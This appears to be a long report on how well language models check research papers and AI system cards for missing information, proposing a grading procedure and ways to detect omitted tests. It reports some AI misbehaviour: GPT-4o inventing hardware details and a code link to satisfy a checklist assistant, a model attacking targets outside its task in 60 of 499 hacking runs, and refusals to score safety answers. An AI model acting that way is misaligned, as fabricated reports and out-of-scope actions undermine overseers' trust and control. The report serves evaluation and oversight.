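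Some results for single items look wrong. GPT-4o-mini classified only 1.6% of papers as discussing whether their findings would apply to other patients. In the 150 newer papers that He and colleagues' experts labelled, this item was missing from at most 56%. Authors may have become much better at discussing it, but it is more likely that the model applied the criterion too strictly.

The trend does not show that CONSORT caused the improvement, because journals grew stricter about many things over these decades. CONSORT was first published in 1996, so earlier papers could not have followed it. The collection also included only free-to-read papers.

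### Why the results differ so much

GPT-4o-mini flagged too many items as missing, while most of the models in the larger comparison marked items as reported by default. One plausible reason for the difference is the form of the request. He et al. asked the models to list only the items that were missing and those that did not apply, so any item a model overlooked counted as reported. Srinivasan et al. required an answer and an explanation for every item, so the model could not skip one.

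A third study complicates this explanation. In February 2025, Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo, in *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models*, gave three chatbots 50 trial manuscripts as first submitted to the *BMJ*. Each chatbot had to complete the whole checklist in one go and quote the passage that reported each item. Gemini 2.0 Flash did very well.

The table compares the three studies. The percentages and F1 scores are calculated from published results, except for He and colleagues' F1 scores. The calculation for Di Girolamo and colleagues assumes that "sensitivity" meant the share of omissions found. Their short report does not say so, but its counts are consistent only if the term refers to a label that applied to about 15% of the items.

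| Study | Model | Omissions found | Flags that were right | F1 for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 81% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 86% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 79% | 42% | 0.54 |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 70% | 0.82 |
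| Di Girolamo and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 94% | 0.70 |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 0.33 |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | not given | not given | 0.385 |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | not given | not given | 0.166 |

All three studies tested GPT-4o, which had F1 scores of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.17. OpenAI updated the model between studies, and the papers differed, but either change seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A weak score in one of these studies is therefore poor evidence that a model can't find omissions.

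Gemini's result shows that a single request for the whole checklist can work. Requiring the chatbots to produce a row with a quotation for every item, instead of a list of faults, may have helped. But the scores exclude the items that the chatbots left undecided (12% for Gemini and 20% for Claude). Only one person prepared the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

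The reference labels are another likely cause of the differences, because two teams may test different things when they turn the same CONSORT item into a label. CONSORT-TM records whether any sentence addresses an item, which is a lenient standard. He and colleagues also counted an inadequate description as missing, so their models had to judge how much detail was enough. Morrison and Lagisz (2026), in *Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool*, argue that reporting checklists suit authors better than assessors, who need a shorter tool that different people can apply in the same way.

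The results could also depend on which parts of the paper the model receives. He et al. left out information in tables and figures, where authors often report patients' baseline characteristics. This would lead models to flag reported information as missing, but it can't explain why they missed real omissions.

No study has properly tested these explanations by changing only the form of the request while keeping the model, papers and reference labels the same. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It broke CONSORT and its counterpart for protocols into 119 narrow questions. One question is whether the authors reported that the trial stopped early, and another is who made that decision. A sentence classifier first picked out the relevant passages, and GPT-5 then answered each question from those passages alone.

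On 40 papers, this combination had an average F1 of 0.822 across all the possible answers, not just "missing". When experts picked the passages instead, the score rose to 0.893, so some errors came from the search and not from GPT-5. In a side test with ten questions and ten papers, GPT-5 received the full text and scored 0.476. Asking it to find the relevant passage first raised the score to 0.591.

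These results suggest that narrow questions aren't enough by themselves, since GPT-5 did badly when given narrow questions and a full paper. However, the side test was tiny, and its questions were harder than "met or not met". Searching first also has a drawback. If the classifier finds no relevant passage, the system automatically records the item as unreported or impossible to assess, so GPT-5 can't correct the error if the classifier missed one. Checking one paper this way cost $1.45.

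For events that may not have happened, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest asking first whether the event occurred and, if so, whether the authors described it properly. This would help with a trial that clearly stopped early. It can't help when a paper doesn't mention the event, because the checker can't tell from the paper whether it occurred. Whoever runs the checker has to decide beforehand how to interpret a missing mention.

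### Three models, three compliance scores

A checker's score can depend on the model it uses, which is a concern for anyone comparing journals or developers. Tsybulnik and colleagues gave three models the same 20 immunology trials and the same instructions. Average measured compliance was 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

No people labelled the 20 papers, so nobody knows which model was most accurate. Claude may have been the most careful or just the strictest. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper explained its background and aims. They disagreed most on whether it explained why the trial ended, one of the four items that Srinivasan and colleagues had to drop. On individual items, agreement between pairs of models ranged from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.49, lower than the 0.53 for two trained readers on allocation concealment.

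The scoring rule lowered all three averages because it counted items that did not apply as zero. A perfect paper with four inapplicable items would score 33 out of 37, or 89%, and miss the 90% threshold that Tsybulnik and colleagues used as a mark of high quality. Five papers passed under ChatGPT-4o's scoring and none under the other two models' scoring, but these counts depend as much on the threshold as on the papers.

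In an earlier preprint, *Large Language Models for Detecting CONSORT Guideline Compliance*, ChatGPT-4o also gave the highest average, 81%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55%. The final paper used different versions of Claude and Gemini, and their order was reversed, so the results don't support calling Claude strict and Gemini lenient. A user who switches to a new version during a comparison could mistake the change of model for a change in reporting.

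The preprint also wrongly inferred that the three models were accurate from the similarity between their combined average of 68% and the rates people had found in other trials. A checker could get the right average while flagging the wrong items, and because the three models differ by 26 points, their average may be close to the truth only by luck. The final paper omits this claim and calls for a study in which trained people and models score the same trials.

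### AI trials and abstracts

The other studies mostly measured something easier than finding omissions. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two versions each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 in April 2024. The models checked reports of 41 medical AI trials against the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the CONSORT checklist for such trials. The best, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the labels in a published review on 86.5% of items, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%.

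When Luo and colleagues labelled the trials themselves, the best model's agreement fell to 81.6%. The two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.65, so part of the model's apparent error depends on which set it is compared with. The study also reports a "recall" for each item but calculates it with the formula for precision, so it doesn't measure how many omissions the models missed.

*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) tested freely available models on trial abstracts, which give a checker less text to search than full reports. The models answered one question at a time about abstracts of trials on COVID-19 and on preventing depression in young people. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, answered 85% of the questions correctly when given five worked examples with explanations. It did best on items where nearly all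 the abstracts had the same answer. For the depression abstracts, the correct answer was "no" 70% of the time, so a checker that always answered "no" would have been 70% accurate.

Laï-king and Paroubek read a sample of the model's errors and found that most came from misunderstanding the question. They thought some definitions were too incomplete even for a human reader. Rewriting the questions may therefore improve a checker more cheaply than buying access to a larger model.

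Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, used GPT-4o to score surgical trial abstracts out of 25. On 20 abstracts, its scores had a concordance of 0.71 with those of two experts, where 1 would be perfect, but the confidence interval was wide (0.44 to 0.86). They compared only total scores, so a model that missed one omission and invented another could still appear to agree with the experts.

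GPT-4o also rewrote 651 abstracts using the full papers, and the average score rose from 9.1 to about 17. This suggests that much of the missing information was in the papers and that a model could help authors add it. But GPT-4o also graded the rewrites, and it may have scored its own phrasing too highly.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on models from late 2026. The newest model in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Tsybulnik and colleagues tested without reference labels. The newest model tested against human labels is GPT-5, which Jiang and colleagues ran in February 2026. Several other results come from models that were already old when the studies were published.

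Current models are much more capable, so the worst of these scores are probably out of date. A better model should be less likely to confuse a random list with allocation concealment, or to miss an item halfway down a checklist. Users will still need to specify whether a report that doesn't mention a change of plan should be marked as having an omission, because the two largest studies used opposite rules.

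## Running an automated checker on a system card

Software can already score an AI developer's documentation for a few cents per model. But nobody appears to have published a test of such a checker against human labels on real system cards, so its error rates are unknown. Before relying on a checker, a grader should delete passages from some cards and test whether the checker flags them as missing. A person should also confirm each omission it flags before anyone publishes the result.

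### Tools that already score AI documents

Developers spread their documentation over many pages and label it inconsistently. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information.

Their checker therefore searches the web for each topic, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and passes the results to three language models. Each model labels the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the checker uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

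Mamirov and colleagues did not compare the checker's labels with human ones. They say they validated the checker on many kinds of model, but they seem to mean only that it ran on all of them. Their framework lists 36 topics (the text gives the number as 23), so three votes on each topic for 50 models make 5,400 judgements, at less than a tenth of a cent each. That covers the cost of reading a few search results but not a long system card.

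*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Its tool collects results that other people have entered in databases and shows which fields are empty, but it doesn't read system cards. For 96.5% of the results, at least one detail needed to rerun the test was missing, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

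A developer may have published the temperature without anyone copying it into the database, so an empty field doesn't always mean the developer left it out. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive record. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a record scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks the database has yet to describe.

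Ghosh and colleagues checked by hand how well the software recognises different names for the same thing. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They did not check whether the original documents contained the information missing from the empty fields. Still, the project has some good rules. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind it, says that every score links to its source, nobody fills gaps by guesswork, and developers can report errors.

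Only one of these projects compared language models with people on AI documentation. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used 120 extracts from technical documents of the kind the EU AI Act requires. Each extract described an imaginary high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring. Ten language models and three people with legal training rated how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act, on a scale from 1 to 5.

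Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the median human rating. It was within one point on 113 of the 120 extracts, and its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.863. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient, rating 54.2% of the extracts above the human median and only 1.7% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the human ratings.

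These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than checking a system card. A language model wrote the extracts, and each was short and dealt with a single article. Grading a system card may require finding one sentence in 200 pages.

### Why xAI scores about 80% on one scale and 14 on another

xAI scores about 80% on the Atlas, roughly the same as Anthropic. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which people decide the scores, gave Anthropic about 45 points out of 100 (both 43 and 46 appear in the paper). It gave xAI 14, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score.

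Much of the difference comes from the questions. The table groups the topics on each scale.

| Topic | Share of the Atlas score | Share of the Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, safety tests and safeguards | 49% | 10% |
| Training data | 15% | 20% |
| Computing power, hardware and energy | 5% | 9% |
| Use of the released model, policies and accountability | 10% | 36% |
| Basic facts about the model, its release and other topics | 21% | 25% |

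A company that describes its safety tests but not its suppliers, customers or energy use will score much higher on the Atlas than on the Index. xAI's two scores could both be right. If only 17 of the Index's 100 questions matched topics on the Atlas, and xAI earned all 14 of its points on those, it would score 82% on the shared topics.

Anthropic's scores give a rough idea of how much the questions matter. If the Atlas is accurate for Anthropic, different questions and stricter marking lower a score by about 35 points. If they lower xAI's score by the same amount, they account for about half of its 66-point gap, and checker error could account for up to the remaining 31 points or so.

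This is only a guess. The checker may also rate Anthropic too highly, in which case error accounts for more. On the other hand, xAI may disclose mainly what the Atlas covers. The Index team collected the information on both companies itself, but Anthropic responded to its initial score and xAI apparently did not. This may also have widened the gap between them.

The checker's scores may be unreliable. The project's live dashboard, also called *AI Transparency Atlas*, gives a topic full marks if any information is present and none otherwise, so a passing mention counts as much as a detailed account. Its section scores work out to 93.5% for Grok 4 and 87% for GPT-5. Grok 3 gets 100% for critical risks such as biological weapons and hacking, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Yet Mamirov and colleagues thought GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluation sections of the five leading models they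 reviewed.

The checker's web searches could explain some of this. If an outside researcher publishes a blog post about jailbreaking Grok, the checker may find it and credit xAI with the information. We would learn more about checker error by having two people check all 36 labels for one Grok model by hand than by comparing the totals.

Human researchers also miss information. When Wan and colleagues compared an AI search agent with their own researchers, on average the agent missed eight of the researchers' findings per company but added 13 that they had not found. For xAI, it missed four and added 13. The team reviewed everything the agent retrieved before using any of it.

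### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

Machine learning conferences began experimenting with automated checkers before anyone used them on system cards. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist about their paper. In an early experiment, *ReviewerGPT* (Liu and Shah, 2023) had GPT-4 check these answers against one graduate student's labels. If a paper contained nothing on an item, the student based the label on what its authors would have known, so the label did not record whether the paper omitted the item.

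*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 trial in which NeurIPS authors could try a checker on their own papers before submitting them. Reviewers did not see the results. GPT-4 received one of the 15 checklist questions at a time, along with the paper and the authors' answer and justification. It wrote comments and rated the answer as fine or in need of improvement.

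Authors used the assistant 234 times. Each time, it flagged 8 to 13 of the 15 checklist questions as needing improvement. About 70% of the authors who completed a survey afterwards still found it useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy, often because the assistant had overlooked something in the paper, and 14 cited excessive strictness. There were no reference labels, so the assistant's omission recall and flag precision are unknown.

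Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could satisfy the assistant without improving their papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications up to three times in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware for one answer and a web address for the code in another, and the assistant gave both full marks.

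This worked because the assistant accepted the authors' justifications as evidence. *PLOS ONE*'s unverified ARRIVE forms had the same weakness. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an author who fabricated results can tick "yes" for every item.

Newer conference checkers test the work itself. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent used at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Submitting authors first declared which tables and figures their code could reproduce, and under what conditions. The agent then ran the code where it could and compared the output with the paper. A person had to approve each reported problem before the authors saw it.

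The agent examined 133 tables and figures in 36 papers, and its checks succeeded for only 48. But 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks did not justify asking the authors for anything, for example because the full experiment took too long to run or the data were private. After human review, the organisers contacted authors about 20 issues in ten papers, and eventually closed them all. Judging the authors by the number of unsuccessful checks would have greatly overstated their carelessness.

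The authors' declarations in the checklists also affected the agent's judgement. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers with blank checklists, the agent sometimes ran different code or changed its decision on whether to ask for corrections. A person grading a system card could make a similar comparison by running the checker with and without the developer's completed checklist, then reading the passages behind every label that changed.

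### A procedure for system cards

No study has tested this whole procedure. It combines the steps that worked in the studies of trial reports with fixes for the problems described above. Like scoring by hand, it starts with a checklist, such as STREAM, and a list of the tests to grade.

1. Ask about one criterion for one test at a time, and name the test. "How many questions were in the virology test?" is better than "Does the card give the number of questions?", because the card almost certainly gives it for some test. Ten tests with 20 criteria each require 200 queries.

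2. Ask separately whether the criterion applies. Decide beforehand what to do when the card doesn't settle this. If a developer doesn't explain who or what graded the answers, for example, a person should decide whether the criteria for human graders apply. Otherwise the checker may label them "not applicable" by default, as models often did with trial reports.

3. Require an exact quotation and a page number for every "reported" label. An ordinary text search can then confirm that the quotation is in the card. This catches invented quotations, but a person still has to judge whether a genuine one answers the question.

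4. Include the tables, charts and appendices, and compare a few pages of the converted text with the original. The NeurIPS assistant ignored figures, and its software had trouble with joined letters such as "fi".

5. Decide whether linked documents count. As in scoring by hand, the checker can score Anthropic's cards with and without the Risk Report. Web search should be off in both cases.

6. Use at least three models from different developers, and don't change versions partway through a comparison. With three possible labels, three models can each choose a different one, so a majority vote won't always produce an answer.

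7. Have a person settle every disagreement, confirm every omission before publication and read a random sample of the items that all the models labelled "reported".

The last step can take a lot of work. Suppose three models choose between "reported" and "missing", and each is wrong on 20% of items, independently of the others. They will all agree on

$$0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 52\%$$

of the items, which leaves 96 of the 200 for a person. If each model is wrong on 10%, 54 are left. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so there will probably be fewer disagreements but more errors that all three share. The random sample is there to catch these.

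### Testing the checker by deleting passages

A grader can measure a checker's omission recall by creating omissions. Two people find passages that clearly satisfy a criterion, such as a sentence giving the number of virologists who took a test. They delete each passage from a copy of the card and run the checker on the edited copy. They also run it on the original, because a flag that appears both times doesn't show that the checker noticed the deletion.

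Testers who delete information from a card to see whether the checker notices have to remove it everywhere, because it may also be in the summary, a table or an appendix. They should also tidy the surrounding text, since an empty heading would reveal the deletion. If the published card was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce the deleted sentence, which is another reason to search the edited copy for every quotation.

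Suppose the checker catches 54 of 60 deletions, an omission recall of 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p = 0.9$ is the measured recall, $n = 60$ is the number of deletions and $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. The result is about 80% to 95%. With only 20 deletions and 18 catches, the recall would still be 90%, but the interval would be about 70% to 97%.

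The formula treats the deletions as independent. If all 60 come from one card, the result may not apply to another developer's cards, so it is better to use several cards. Goldberg and colleagues planted errors in some checklists while adjusting the assistant's instructions. This is a sensible way to improve a checker, but the final test needs cards not used for the adjustments.

Deletions are probably easier to catch than real omissions, which are often vague statements. The test should therefore also include passages that have been made vague instead of deleted, for example by changing "the average score of 36 virologists was 22%" to "the model scored above human experts". Results for deletions and vague statements should be reported separately, because a checker that catches 95% of the former might catch only half of the latter.

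The untouched criteria give the false alarm rate. If two people agree that a card satisfies 150 criteria and the checker flags 30 of them, the rate is 20%.

### Why flags are less reliable on better cards

Suppose a checker has an omission recall of 0.9 and wrongly flags 23% of reported items, as GPT-4o-mini did in Srinivasan and colleagues' study of trial reports. If 50 of its 200 judgements on a system card concern real omissions, it will correctly flag $0.9 \times 50 = 45$ of them. It will also flag $0.23 \times 150 \approx 35$ of the reported items, so only 57% of its flags will be correct. The table compares this card with one that has fewer omissions and one that has more.

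| Real omissions in 200 judgements | True flags | False flags | Flag precision | True compliance | Compliance according to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 44 | 17% | 95% | 74% |
| 50 | 45 | 35 | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| 100 | 90 | 23 | 80% | 50% | 44% |

The checker's flags are right four times out of five on the worst card but only one time in six on the best, so a developer that reports nearly everything would have good reason to complain if someone published the raw flags. The checker also understates the differences between cards. The best card's true compliance is 20 points higher than the middle card's, but the checker measures a difference of only about 13 points.

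The total can be corrected in the same way as the compliance figure for the 21,041 trial reports. If $N$ is the number of judgements, $r$ the omission recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{real omissions} \approx \frac{\text{flags} - fN}{r - f}$$

For 80 flags, this gives $(80 - 46)/0.67 \approx 51$ omissions. The recall from the deletion test could be from 80% to 95%, which would put the number between about 47 and 60. The correction is useful for comparing developers, but it doesn't show which flags are right. Somebody still has to check the flags by hand, although reading 80 of them is much less work than making 200 judgements from scratch.

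### Long cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection comparing the cards of 28 models. The NeurIPS assistant read only the first 15,000 words of a long paper, so it would have stopped a little over halfway through the card. Current models can handle much longer documents, but they may still overlook a sentence or attribute a detail about one test to another.

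Splitting the card into sections makes each search easier. However, a developer may describe its threat model or prompting method once for all the tests, and a checker given only the virology section will flag these as missing. Every query should therefore include the general sections.

The deletion test can show whether the card's length is a problem for the checker. Suppose the grader spreads the deletions evenly through the card. If the checker catches 19 of 20 in the first third but only 12 of 20 in the middle third, it needs to be given the card in shorter sections.

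### Text written to satisfy the checker

A developer can run a public checker on its draft as often as it likes. This helps if the developer then adds a missing detail, such as the number of questions in an evaluation, but it might instead add a sentence that sounds complete and contains no useful information.

Mamirov and colleagues recognised this risk and argued that their checker resists it because superficial statements score lower than detailed ones. But the dashboard lacks this protection because any information on a topic earns full marks.

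The best defence is to have a person read the quotations and judge whether an outsider could use them to interpret the score. It also helps to ask for specific details. A checker might answer "yes" to "Does the card describe the human comparison?" after finding the sentence "we used appropriate human baselines", but that sentence doesn't contain the answer to "How many people took the test, and what was their training?"

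These checks don't protect against false statements. Dong and colleagues could run the authors' code, but outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's private biology tests, so the checker can't verify the reported numbers.

### A developer's own model as the checker

A developer's own model might be too lenient when checking the developer's system card. It may favour text that resembles its own writing, especially if the developer used it to draft the card. The developer also controls the model's training. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for system cards.

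In *AIReg-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote the extracts and several other OpenAI models rated them. GPT-4o and o3 mini were more lenient than the human raters, but GPT-5 and o3 were slightly stricter. These results don't suggest that OpenAI models consistently favour each other's writing, though Marino and colleagues did not design the study to test for this, and none of these models rated its own writing.

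Even so, there is little reason to risk using the developer's own model when others are available. A competitor's model may be biased in the other direction, so it makes sense to use models from at least two other developers and publish each model's labels separately. The developer can still use its own model to find gaps in a draft.

Some models may also refuse to read the most important sections. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compares how two language models and two human raters scored AI models' answers on safety tests. The language models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. A checker could likewise refuse to assess a card's description of biological weapons tests. The software should record a refusal as "no answer" and pass the item to a person,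 because counting it as an omission would penalise the developer for describing a dangerous test in detail.

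## Finding tests and results that were left out altogether

A system card reads the same whether the developer ran a test and left it out or never ran it. To tell the difference, a grader needs another record of what the developer planned, did or found. Medicine has good records of this kind in public registries, where researchers state their plans before a trial, and in regulators' files, which include trials that were never published in a journal. Graders of system cards have to piece together a weaker record from several places.

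### Comparing trials with their registered plans

A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. If researchers choose which to emphasise after seeing the results, they can make a chance finding look like the purpose of the trial. They are therefore supposed to specify a primary outcome (the main one) and any secondary outcomes before they start. CONSORT allows later changes if researchers declare and explain them in the paper.

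Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how well this works at five leading journals, all on CONSORT's list of endorsers: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They took all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before it began or, if they found none, the registry entry as it stood then. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every outcome. This took one to seven hours per trial.

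The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome entirely. Authors also added 365 outcomes without declaring the additions, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The team sent a correction letter to the journal for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, and 23 letters were published. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the other two journals put theirs online. Editors at *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although the papers they published included extra ones. *NEJM* also said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which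 to worship", but CONSORT does not prohibit changes.

Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies altered any trial's conclusions, and many may have been harmless. They cite an earlier review in which switched outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials where researchers could check for this.

A registry entry that researchers write or edit after a trial has begun can't show what they originally planned, so the team retrieved archived versions. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol dated from before the trial began. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, two in registries and one in a protocol, all from the same period.

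### The trials in the FDA's files

A comparison with the registry also fails if the researchers never registered the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a fuller record, because a company that wants approval for a new drug must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records with the published literature on 12 antidepressants.

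The FDA's files contained 74 antidepressant trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 trials were unpublished in total, so 22 of the 36 negative or questionable trials never appeared. Most of the other 14 looked more favourable in the journals than they had to the FDA's reviewers. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, more than 90% of them apparently successful, while the FDA had judged 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

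Some of this came from the outcome switching that COMPare looked for. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. Ten negative trials among these 105 were published as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones.

Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of negative trials published in a way that agreed with the FDA rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% (7 of 15) for the newer ones. The newer drugs' advantage over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap half as large as the one for the older drugs.

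Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, shows why checking a registry isn't enough. The FDA's files contain seven trials of it, two positive and five negative. The two positive trials had registry numbers and appeared in journals. Turner and colleagues found neither a registry number nor a publication for the five negative trials, which had enrolled 2,050 patients. Some of those trials may have started before registration became a requirement in 2005, but anyone relying on the registry and the journals would have found only the two positive trials.

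The strength of the bias varies by type of drug. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made a similar comparison and found that four of 24 trials were unpublished. The drugs' average effect in those four was about half that in the published trials, but leaving them out hardly changed the overall estimate.

### Outside records for a system card

The table lists records that someone grading a system card could use.

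| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety framework | A type of risk the developer promised to test but did not cover | It may not name individual tests |
| The previous card | A test that has disappeared, or an old score that has changed | Neither card may mention a test |
| Outside evaluators' reports | A finding the developer left out or softened | Evaluators can report only on what they had access to |
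| Benchmark owners' results | A score that depends on the developer's choice of format or settings | Owners cannot always test the model |
| Changelogs and saved copies | A corrected score or deleted passage | A developer may not log every change |
| Staff disclosures | A test the developer never showed to anyone outside | Outsiders can rarely verify them |

A framework is most useful when the developer has stated what it will publish. McCaslin and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI has promised to report the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks. A grader can therefore notice if a whole category is missing, but not if a single test is missing from a category that includes others. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has used OpenAI's framework this way in a complaint against the company.

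Outside evaluators may find behaviour that the developer's own tests don't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model could have cheated on a hard hacking task by attacking a planted "honeypot" service, but never did. In the same card, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. If OpenAI had left this result out, readers could have learned of it only from the institute.

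Benchmark owners can check a developer's scores. SecureBio did this for OpenAI's o3, and its results showed a gain in virology that the model's card had not shown. Benchmark owners can also count refusals differently. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a question, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted these substitute answers, but dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. The owner of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

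Several recent cards contain results that changed. In the changelog for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced its ARC-AGI-1 chart, which showed scores on public test questions, with one showing the benchmark owner's scores on questions that are not fully public. Anthropic also corrected a statement that it had trained the model only on the public training questions. It had mixed the public training and test questions and trained on part of the mixture, so the public test was no longer a clean measure. Anthropic did not say how the mistake had happened.

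GPT-5.5's reported score on a prompt injection test changed between two of OpenAI's system cards. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of the attacks at release, according to thezvi, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives it a score of 1.000 on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI's general explanation is that it tests recent versions of older models, so their scores "may vary slightly" from those in earlier cards. But the failure rate fell from 3.7% to less than 0.05%, which is more than a slight change. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after release. The new score doesn't make GPT-5.6 look better, because GPT-5.6 also scored 1.000 and so appears to have made no progress.

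The wording of a commitment can change as well. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic first described a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, then changed this to "all future frontier models". Its reason was that the commitment in the previous card had included the word "frontier", which a grader could check by opening that card.

Readers can find some changes to a system card only by comparing it with a saved copy. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. The notice doesn't give the old scores, so readers of the current card can't tell how large the error was. Outside services such as ConductAtlas (2026) log dated versions of these documents, but many of the changes they flag are trivial. For example, one alert about the GPT-5.5 card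 concerned only the list of related articles beside it.

### Two OpenAI cards compared

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and the GPT-6 Astra card eight weeks later. This comparison covers the sections on harmful content, robustness, health, factual errors, alignment and monitoring, but not those on bias or dangerous capabilities. The covered sections of the July card contain 16 evaluations, counting the two prompt injection tests separately. Ten reappear in the Astra card, some under new names. The table sorts the other six.

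| Evaluation in the GPT-5.6 card | What the Astra card has instead | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: Connectors | Harder automated attacks | Retired with a reason |
| Prompt injection: Search and Function-Calling | Harder automated attacks | Retired with a reason |
| Accidental destruction of data | Destructive actions in simulated workplaces | Probably replaced |
| Asking users for confirmation | The same workplace tests, with and without a confirmation policy | Probably replaced |
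| Forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT | No counterpart in these sections | Unexplained |
| Forecast of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT | No counterpart in these sections | Unexplained |

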